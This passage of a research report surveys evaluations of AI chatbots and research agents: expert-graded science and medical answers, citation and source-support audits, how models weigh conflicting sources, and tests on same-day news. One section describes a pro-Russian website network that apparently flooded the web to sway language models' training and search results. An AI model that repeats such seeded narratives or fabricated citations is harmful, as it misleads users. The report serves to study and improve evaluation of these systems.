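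An older study, *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), shows that instructions can shift such scores. In 2023, the team collected answers to 300 questions about climate change, drawn from popular web searches, common myths rephrased as questions, and Wikipedia articles. The rubric covered 30 possible faults in eight areas, four on presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four on content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty).

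Three people with a relevant education rated each answer, with the help of critiques written by GPT-4. Most of the models wrote clear, correct prose but scored lower on content. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4 scored 4.43 for correct language but 2.72 for completeness and 2.73 for conveying uncertainty. The researchers then described the grading criteria in the prompt, keeping the same model and sources. The score for completeness rose to 2.97 and the score for conveying uncertainty to 2.92, while style fell from 4.33 to 4.10. The gains are small, and the limit of three or four sentences per answer left little room for completeness.

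The systems also had unequal access to papers. Venugopalan and Kim report that only 765 of the 1,726 experimental papers that NotebookLM and the custom system could read were openly available on the web. The study therefore compares systems that differ in which papers they can reach, how they search them, what instructions they have and which model writes the answer. To isolate the effect of curation, researchers would need to run the same model with and without the papers, and with and without the instruction to present several views.

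Google makes NotebookLM and employs many of the study's authors. Blind grading offers some protection against favoritism by hiding each system's name, but a grader who has seen a few answers divided into "Perspective 1", "Perspective 2" and "Perspective 3" can probably recognize the next answer from the same system.

### The recurring faults

All six systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer, and the experts were surprised by how competent many of the other answers were. The main faults were in answers that required judgment about the literature.

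One problem was that the models presented speculation as accepted consensus. The web-searching systems cited popular articles, unreviewed preprints, and theoretical papers with speculative interpretations, often without caveat. The answers' confident tone made the speculation harder to spot.

Another error was citing superseded findings as if they were current. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and physicists classify the pairing by its symmetry. When asked about the symmetry in cuprates, NotebookLM cited early evidence for a type called s-wave in one group of compounds, although later papers in its collection had overturned that view. The answer added that other evidence pointed to d-wave pairing in some of these materials, but it presented the two as competing views, which made a settled point look contested.

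The same answer cited neutron scattering as evidence about the pairing, although none of the cited papers mentioned that technique and it does not measure pairing. The systems also could not read graphs. For a question about the size of vortices in these superconductors, the experts wanted a particular microscope image whose scale bar shows that the vortices extend about 100 angstroms. Neither of the two systems that supplied images found it.

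A model can also present speculation as consensus when it summarizes a single paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research warranted. For example, a study might report that children in one country who had several CT scans developed slightly more brain tumors than other children. The summary "CT scans cause brain tumors" leaves out the country, the age group, the number of scans and the size of the effect, and presents an association as a cause.

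Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued. Choosing better papers would not prevent this error, because it occurs after the model has the right paper. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, which may help with overstatements that vary from run to run but is less likely to help with those that appear every time.

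### Newer models and research agents

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tests models from the summer of 2026 and avoids some of the problems of the superconductivity study. It uses the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already led a review of that literature, which consists of 102 articles, including 18 that discuss the plume in substance. The researchers gave all 102 articles and the same prompt to three tools: Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM. Each tool wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes.

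Two specialists graded the syntheses blind, and the researchers standardized the citation format so that it would not reveal which tool had written a synthesis. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the earlier review. They scored five qualities, including accuracy and insight, from 1 to 5.

| Tool | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | All five qualities (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) | All five qualities (B) |
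|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher on accuracy than on insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. This fits Reviewer B's scores, but Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as much as for accuracy. The prompt may also have limited insight, because it required a source and page for every claim and penalized unsupported statements but didn't call for interpretation.

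The tools repeated two of the faults that the physicists had found. All three overstated how far the literature agrees, and one wrote of "absolute consensus", although they had been prompted not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis reported its sources correctly, and only someone who knew the history of the term would notice their mistake.

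The tools were also poor at classifying articles by how much they covered the plume. They correctly classified all 18 articles with substantial coverage but misclassified between 34 and 66 of the 84 that mention the plume only in passing. Someone relying on that classification would greatly overestimate how much research there is on the subject.

Claude Code cited 79 articles in its synthesis, including all 18 substantial ones, so 23% of the articles it cited were substantial. Codex cited 27 articles, including 13 of the 18, so 48% were substantial. A coverage score alone would favor Claude Code, but a reader who wants to know which articles matter might prefer Codex's shorter list.

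Another part of the study supports the suspicion that access matters as much as curation. When the tools had to find the articles themselves, Codex found 42 of the 102 and Claude Code found 15. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79. The login also gave the tools access to websites that had blocked them, so the library's subscriptions may not account for all of the gain. The web-searching systems in the superconductivity study may likewise have missed many papers because they couldn't open them.

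Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have scored poorly on harder work. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tested three agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Specialists wrote the tasks, each with traps for an agent that follows surface patterns. The researchers graded each report with about 15 pass-or-fail checks and a specialist rubric that ran from 0 to 3. An acceptable report had to average more than 2.5 on the rubric and pass more than 80% of the checks.

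OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard on 15.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12.9% each. The difference is only two tasks, 11 against nine, which is far too small to rank them. None of the agents averaged above 2, the score for "adequate". The traps make these tasks harder than a typical request. The researchers' employer, Deccan AI, also sells data for AI development, so it has an interest in showing that models still need such data. The results are still useful to consider alongside high scores on questions with short answers.

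### Medical answers

Medical graders often score answers by the harm they could do. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts on each subject rated the answers. They rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

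BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. The graders also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" calls for a list, and each added item increases the chance of recommending something useless or harmful.

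Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, so the figure of a fifth does not describe ordinary use. They acknowledge that this design may have overstated the problem. The chatbots were also old, and included ChatGPT 3.5 from 2022 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*).

Tests with less adversarial questions have found fewer dangerous answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* describes a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots answered patients' requests for medical advice, and between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, from September 2026, graders judged 16 of 150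 answers about recurrent mouth ulcers potentially unsafe, though five of those involved only minor risks.

These studies don't show how well a human expert would have done on the same rubric. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* made that comparison for questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots', and considered 9.8% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots'. The scoring may have favored longer answers, since an answer could count as incorrect for leaving out key information, and a busy surgeon may write less than a chatbot does. But without such a comparison, readers can easily assume that an expert would have made no mistakes.

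### Models in place of experts

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of specialists. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested whether models could stand in for people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computer networks for attacks. Six professionals completed a questionnaire on how their centers use AI. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, received a description of each person and answered the questionnaire ten times in that person's place.

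A model's ten answers for the same person were much more similar to each other than to the expert's real answers. The ten answers overlapped only partly, but their similarity to the real ones was close to zero in most cases. A human expert given the same descriptions might have done little better, because nobody can work out from a job title and an industry how many alerts a particular team has automated, and the six professionals also differed widely from each other.

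The researchers' second test is more informative because it asked about a group. The models estimated how 20 practitioners in an earlier study had divided on each question. Each model gave nearly the same estimates all ten times. By one measure of overall shape, these were close to the real results, but by a chi-square measure most of them were far off. If *p*ᵢ is the share that the model assigns to option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the real share, the measure is

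*χ*² = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² / *q*ᵢ

Dividing by the real share makes errors about rare options count for more. If practitioners split 50 to 50 and the model estimates 60 to 40, the result is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04. If they split 95 to 5 and the model estimates 85 to 15, the error is also ten percentage points, but the model has tripled the minority's share, and the result is 0.01/0.95 + 0.01/0.05, or about 0.21. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that the models tended to give rare options too much weight.

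In a comparison with industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' estimates were stable but did not follow changes in what practitioners reported. When the models played individual experts, their answers drifted toward moderate statements of generic best practice, even though the experts were described differently.

### Limits of expert grading

The superconductivity study required a great deal of expert labor. Six systems answering 67 questions produce 402 answers, and scoring each on four qualities takes 1,608 judgments even with only one grader per answer. Guo and colleagues say that only a small number of people in the world could answer questions at this level, and that the method does not scale to other fields or even to newer models.

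Model judges can take over part of the work once specialists have written down what a good answer contains. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models can check research reports against such a list. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria that a report met and on criteria that it didn't. If a judge is right about 94.7% of the time on each item and its errors are independent, it will grade every item correctly on a ten-item list, like the one for quantum critical points, only about 58% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing systems over many questions, but not for judging a single answer. Checking against a list also misses any important point that the specialists left out.

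Specialists sometimes overlook relevant work in their own field. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared the papers physicists had found on their own with references from three mid-2025 AI tools. For every tool, the largest group was papers the physicists had found and the tool had missed. But the comparison also had a category for relevant papers the tool had found and the physicists had missed. If graders treat their own list as complete, they may penalize an answer for including relevant material they missed.

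With few graders, the result can depend on who they are. In the weather study, the two reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time. Scores chosen at random from 1 to 5 would match 20% of the time and fall within one point 52% of the time. Reviewer A was more lenient, scoring almost a point higher on average, which explains part of the disagreement. But leniency alone can't explain why A ranked Codex last and B ranked it first.

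Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are concrete. In the study of mouth ulcers, agreement on whether answers were safe reached 0.855, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians can probably agree more easily on whether advice would delay urgent treatment than meteorologists can on whether a paragraph is insightful. But as the mouth ulcer study notes, consistent ratings do not prove that the rubric measures the right thing.

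Graders may also take a side in the dispute an answer describes. Suppose two physicists who favor rival theories grade two answers for balance from 0 to 2. The first answer presents both theories fairly, but each physicist gives it a 1 because they think it is too generous to the other side. The second presents only one theory, so its supporter gives it a 2 and the opponent a 0. Both answers average 1. Publishing the individual scores and each grader's position would reveal the difference. An audit can also build the experts' disagreement into its answer key.

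The weather study has a milder version of this problem. Reviewer A had written the review that criticized other researchers for using "Spanish plume" loosely, and four of the ten themes in the prompt reflected concerns from that review. When a synthesis called the plume a moist layer, it used the term as several published articles do, but Reviewer A had argued against that usage. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge the potential for bias and report the two reviewers' scores separately.

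Results also go out of date before they appear. The answers in the superconductivity study were more than a year old when Google announced its publication in March 2026, and those in the medical study were 14 months old. By then, several of the physicists had noticed that newer models wrote better text, though the broader impression was that they still could not find and use graphs. Al Kalbani and colleagues took only about three months to report on their tools, but they ran each tool once per task, on a single topic. The questions and rubrics stay useful longer than the scores, and other researchers can use them to test new models. They would have to grade the new answers each time, though, and once the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, or even on the experts' expected answers.

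## Tracing answers to the sources they rest on

Many chatbots attach references to their answers, so a patient who asks about CT scans can check an answer without being an expert on radiation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader wants to do. A source audit applies these questions to many answers. To judge whether a source is adequate, the auditor also has to know what else the chatbot could have cited.

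A list of references does not always show where an answer came from. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical information. All nine gave references when the researchers asked, but four gave none until then. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, questioned ten models that answered without searching, and none of their 3,030 responses included an unrequested formal reference. References that a model writes from memory may be useful further reading, but the model did not consult those works to write its answer.

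### Whether the cited document exists

Auditors check a scholarly reference by comparing it with databases of published papers. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each, and treated a reference as real if it scored at least 80. A reference to a real paper can fail this test if the model garbled the title. Another model searched the web for 75 references that the test had rejected and found eight.

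To check a web link, software tries to open it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, then looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, which archives copies of web pages. If an old copy exists, the page has probably moved or closed; otherwise, the model probably invented the address. In the output of ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The archive doesn't save every page, so some real pages that have since closed probably count as invented, although Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds.

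Invented references were among the best-known faults of early chatbots. Naser describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were completely fabricated. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers could find only 60 of 162 references from a tool that used GPT-4.

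How far this has changed depends on the system. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* checked 641 references from three mid-2025 tools. Only 22 cited papers that don't exist, of which 21 came from Gemini and none from ChatGPT Deep Research. Another 64% of the references cited a real paper but got a detail wrong, such as the first author or the year. In July 2026, the researchers repeated one of their eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which produced 44 references with no errors.

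Models that answer from memory still do much worse. The ten models Naser tested, several of them small and cheap, invented or garbled between 11% and 57% of their references, and all ten did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 13 models produced invalid references at rates of 14% to 95%, and that turning on web search had no consistent effect. Search may help only when the system uses it to check the references it writes.

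Agreement between models is unusually good evidence that a cited work exists. When at least three of the models in Naser's study cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Made-up citations rarely match because there are so many ways to invent a paper.

Dead links are also relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, many of them behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors.

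Invented references have entered the literature that chatbots search. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 of them among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000, with the rate up more than 12-fold since 2023. Although these are rare, a chatbot that copies an invented reference from a published paper can cite that real paper for a finding that nobody made.

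### Whether it supports the claim

A cited document may be real but not contain the claim it is cited for. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's references on orthopedic guidelines were correct in every bibliographic detail. The paper describes this figure as an upper bound on reliability, because a reference with correct details can still lead to an irrelevant study.

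To test whether sources support an answer, auditors split it into single claims. For example, "CT scans use radiation, which regulators assume is harmful at any dose" makes two claims, and a page about how scanners work would support only the first. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, checked medical answers this way. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the audit showed valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieved documents. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being fully supported.

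Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. A model split each answer into statements and set aside those that didn't address the question, such as "That's a great question!" Software fetched the full text of the listed sources, and the model judged whether each source supported each statement. About 15% of the links could not be read, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages, and the researchers left those sources out of the calculations that needed the text. Let *C* be 1 if a statement cites a source and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S* be 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up over all pairs of statements and sources,

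*citation accuracy* = Σ *CS* / Σ *C*

*citation thoroughness* = Σ *CS* / Σ *S*

Suppose a chatbot lists three sources, A, B and C, for an answer about CT scans.

| Claim | Cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation | A | A, B, C |
| Regulators assume that no dose is entirely safe | B | B |
| Some biologists argue that cells repair the damage | A | C |
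| A single scan has never harmed anyone | C | None |

Two of the four citations (50%) are accurate. The answer cites two of the five supporting pairs in the table, so its thoroughness is 40%. One claim in four has no support in any listed source. The claim about cell repair has support in the listed sources, but not in the one cited for it.

Venkit and colleagues collected their results in August 2025. On debate questions, they counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against.

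| Research agent | Sources per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

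Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. If hardly any of Perplexity's relevant statements had support, 58% of its citations could be accurate only if most of the accurate ones were on statements the judge had set aside as irrelevant. Four of GPT-5's eight scores were either 87.5% or 12.5%, which is a strange coincidence for averages over hundreds of answers. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. In a check of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The audit is good evidence that agents differed greatly and that a longer list of sources did not mean better support, but the individual percentages are less certain.

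*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, tested 14 models as research agents and found the same contrast between good links and weak support. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But a model judge found the cited claim in the source only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5%.

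When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many pages. The low scores may also be partly due to the scoring rule. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of those sentences.

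The measure that Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy records whether the cited page supports a claim. It can therefore fail a true claim that the page doesn't mention, or pass a false claim that the page also gets wrong. Al Kalbani and colleagues found an example of the second problem in the synthesis that faithfully repeated its sources' misdescription of the Spanish plume. Checking for support can thus make an expert's review quicker, but it can't replace that review. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions.

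### How models weigh documents that conflict

A chatbot that searches for the cancer risk of CT scans will find pages that disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which kind of page a model's answer tends to agree with. They collected real web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and gave a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They ran each pairing in both orders, because models can favor a document for where it appears in the prompt.

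The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line to state that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, seemed to respond more to relevance than to signs of quality. They were given no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment measured the effect of the text and not of its publisher.

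Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) did name the publisher in *The SMeL Test*. They wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of outlets ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site, and labeled each with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three of the models failed, with the range across sources.

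| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is unreliable | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Pick the reliable source when two conflict | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep the unreliable source out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When two sources conflicted, models that reasoned before answering did better, and o3 failed less than 9% of the time in 11 of the 12 pairings. But when the only source available was unreliable, o3 almost always repeated it, and that is when a user most needs a warning. Failure rates for summaries were highest when the source was Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy, so not all of those failures are serious.

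The models could identify the better source but often didn't act on that judgment. While planning one summary, Gemini noted that a fan fiction story should be treated with caution, then included a grant program that appeared only in that story. Some of its other failures seem prudent. In a test with real news articles, Gemini failed 24% of the time when a Reuters article and an unreliable one disagreed about a trivial detail. That figure includes the 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know", so it gave the wrong detail only about 2% of the time.

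*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured these preferences more directly in 13 open-weight models. The researchers gave each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and recorded the probability it assigned to each version. They then attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured the change. If the probability of one version rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when it is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.2.

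Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All the models favored newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition effect by up to 79.2% with further training. A preference for official sources is often sensible, but on low-dose radiation it would favor the regulators' view before any evidence was considered.

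Researchers can also ask a model how credible a source is, as Yang and Menczer did with news outlets in 2025, but its ratings may not match its behavior. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behavior in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behavior but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. An auditor who wants to know which sources shape a chatbot's answers should therefore also test it with conflicting documents.

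### Seeding the web

If models favor pages that match the question and claims that appear often, someone could influence their answers by publishing many such pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about building a language model, describes a prominent case. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. Later investigations found that the network, also known as Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to reach human readers. In a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

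The effect of the seeding itself is open to dispute. Repetition is a plausible way to influence models, given what Schuster and colleagues found, and a third is a high rate. But a chatbot can pick up a false story from many places, so repeating it doesn't prove that the chatbot got it from the network. The rate also depends on the questions, because the network's pages may be the only ones that discuss an obscure rumor but are a few among thousands on a well-covered subject. A rate measured on the network's own narratives is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a seeded answer.

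A better test would be to ask a chatbot ordinary questions with the network's sites available, then again with them blocked. If the answers stayed the same, retrieving those sites would not be the cause, though the model could still have learned the stories in training. The TildeOpen team excluded the network's sites from its training data, but a chatbot that searches the live web would need a separate filter for its search results.

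### What an answer leaves out

An answer can omit half the debate even when its sources fully support every claim. Venkit and colleagues' test for one-sided answers catches only the plainest cases, because an answer passes if it includes a single opposing sentence. Many of their questions were also leading. One was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and a user who asks this may get only reasons why it can't.

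Omission is easier to see across many answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims from 27 models on 155 topics. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to the models, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*, their measure of diversity is

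*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

This score is the exponential of the entropy that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations. It equals the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Ten different claims that appear equally often score 10. If one claim makes up 70% of the total, another 20% and a third 10%, the score is about 2.2.

Models became more diverse over the three years the study covered, except for the Qwen family. Even so, the top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Giving models retrieved pages raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600, though it helped more on some countries' topics than on others. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one.

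A model can score well on diversity and still give poor answers. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to memorization. But every distinct false claim also raises the score, so small models may look more diverse partly because they make more varied mistakes. Also, few people read 40 web pages or ask a chatbot 200 questions about one topic, so a chatbot that told each patient a different fact about CT scans would score well even though no patient would learn much. An auditor should therefore also measure how much of the topic each answer covers.

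### Low overlap with experts' references

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research* reports that less than 6% of references appeared in both the physicists' lists and the models'. That percentage is a share of the combined list. ChatGPT Deep Research, for example, found 18 of the 194 references the eight experts chose, or 9%, but those 18 were only 5.4% of the 333 references on the combined list. The researchers also didn't count some papers as matches even though both had chosen them, because the expert and the model put them in different categories, such as "review" and "recent".

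The choice of denominator matters just as much in the study of clinicians' questions. Librarians had cited 19 of the 162 references that the GPT-4 tool gave. That is 12% of the total, but 32% of the 60 references the researchers could verify.

Both tools had low overlap, but the experts judged 137 of Deep Research's 157 references (87%) relevant, compared with only about half of Gemini's. Even a relevant paper may be a poor choice if it takes the place of a more important one. The models tended to choose papers that matched a project's keywords, while the experts also chose foundational work and papers from neighboring fields. A newcomer who relied on a model's list might learn what others had recently done without learning the theory behind it.

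No second physicist made a list for the same project, so the study can't show how much overlap to expect between two good selections. For the project repeated in 2026, ChatGPT-4o gave 37 distinct papers and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 44. Only seven papers appeared on both lists, less than 10% of the combined total, even though both models had the same instructions. When thousands of papers are relevant and each list has room for 50, low overlap is weak evidence of a bad selection.

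In a stronger test, several specialists would make lists independently, and the auditor would see which works most of them include. If a model omits those works, or omits papers that would change the answer's conclusion, its selection is bad and not just different. The auditor should also look for a pattern in what the model picks. The real papers that Naser's models cited tended to be open-access and heavily cited, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. Al Kalbani and colleagues warn that as more researchers use references from AI tools, the tools' access to papers may influence which ones get cited.

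## Independent tests of public chatbots over time

A laboratory test of the model alone can miss errors that users see, because the documents a chatbot retrieves depend partly on its search system. Such a test also leaves out the hidden system prompt, the user's location and stored history, and any unannounced changes the company makes. Several independent groups have therefore tested chatbots with search and other product features in place, and a few have repeated their tests to see whether the answers change.

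### Apps and developer interfaces

A tester can type questions into a chatbot's app or website, as users do, or write a program that sends them through an API (application programming interface), the service companies offer to software developers. An API is much faster and often lets the tester request a specific version of a model, but the app may run a different version, with different instructions and search settings.

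In 2026, this difference led to a dispute between AI companies and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. From February, before publishing each fact check, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim through their APIs. In the first five months, the reporters found 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

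OpenAI replied that an API test does not reproduce typical use of ChatGPT, and pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The companies have a point about the API, but Google's retest is weak evidence that the website would have done better at the time of the trial. By the time of the retest, Full Fact's articles about the claims were online, where Gemini could find them. In the trial, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the fact check appeared.

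Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. It also asked only about claims it had chosen to investigate, which are harder than most of what people ask about.

System prompts can differ a good deal between products. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two published prompts for the chatbots it tested. Grok's prompt describes its knowledge as continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Claude's gives a cutoff date and instructs it to warn users that it may not know about later events. This could make Claude more cautious about recent news, but the two products also differ in their training and search systems, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt contributes.

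Testers usually begin a new chat for each question so that earlier messages can't affect the answer. This makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out any effect of a user's stored history.

### Accuracy on same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues' preprint gives the full results of the Stanford audit of six chatbots. For 14 days in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from new articles by six BBC services, each in a different language. The questions were about details such as a figure, a date or the city that would host a round of peace talks. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers. The researchers used APIs, so the objection to Full Fact's trial applies here too.

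| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Four chatbots got at least 90% of questions right on events reported within about a day, well above the roughly 60% that the best systems scored on an earlier test of current news in 2022. Gemini 3 Flash missed about one question in 22, and GPT-5 missed about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its tiny lead over Grok means little.

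The five answer options made the questions easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without them. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. Some of the additional errors may have been fairly harmless, because the graders counted replies such as "I could not find" as wrong.

Answer options also help a chatbot that can't look anything up. With search turned off, the chatbots got 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions right, although the events happened after their training and random guessing would score 20%. They could often rule out options using information from their training about the people and places involved.

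The scores measure agreement with a BBC article, which is not always the same as being right. In one case, the article put a television audience at about six million, while a more careful calculation gave 4.95 million. A chatbot that chose 4.95 million would be marked wrong. The researchers say such cases had a limited effect on the totals, but they had not yet checked every question.

### Retrieval and the Hindi gap

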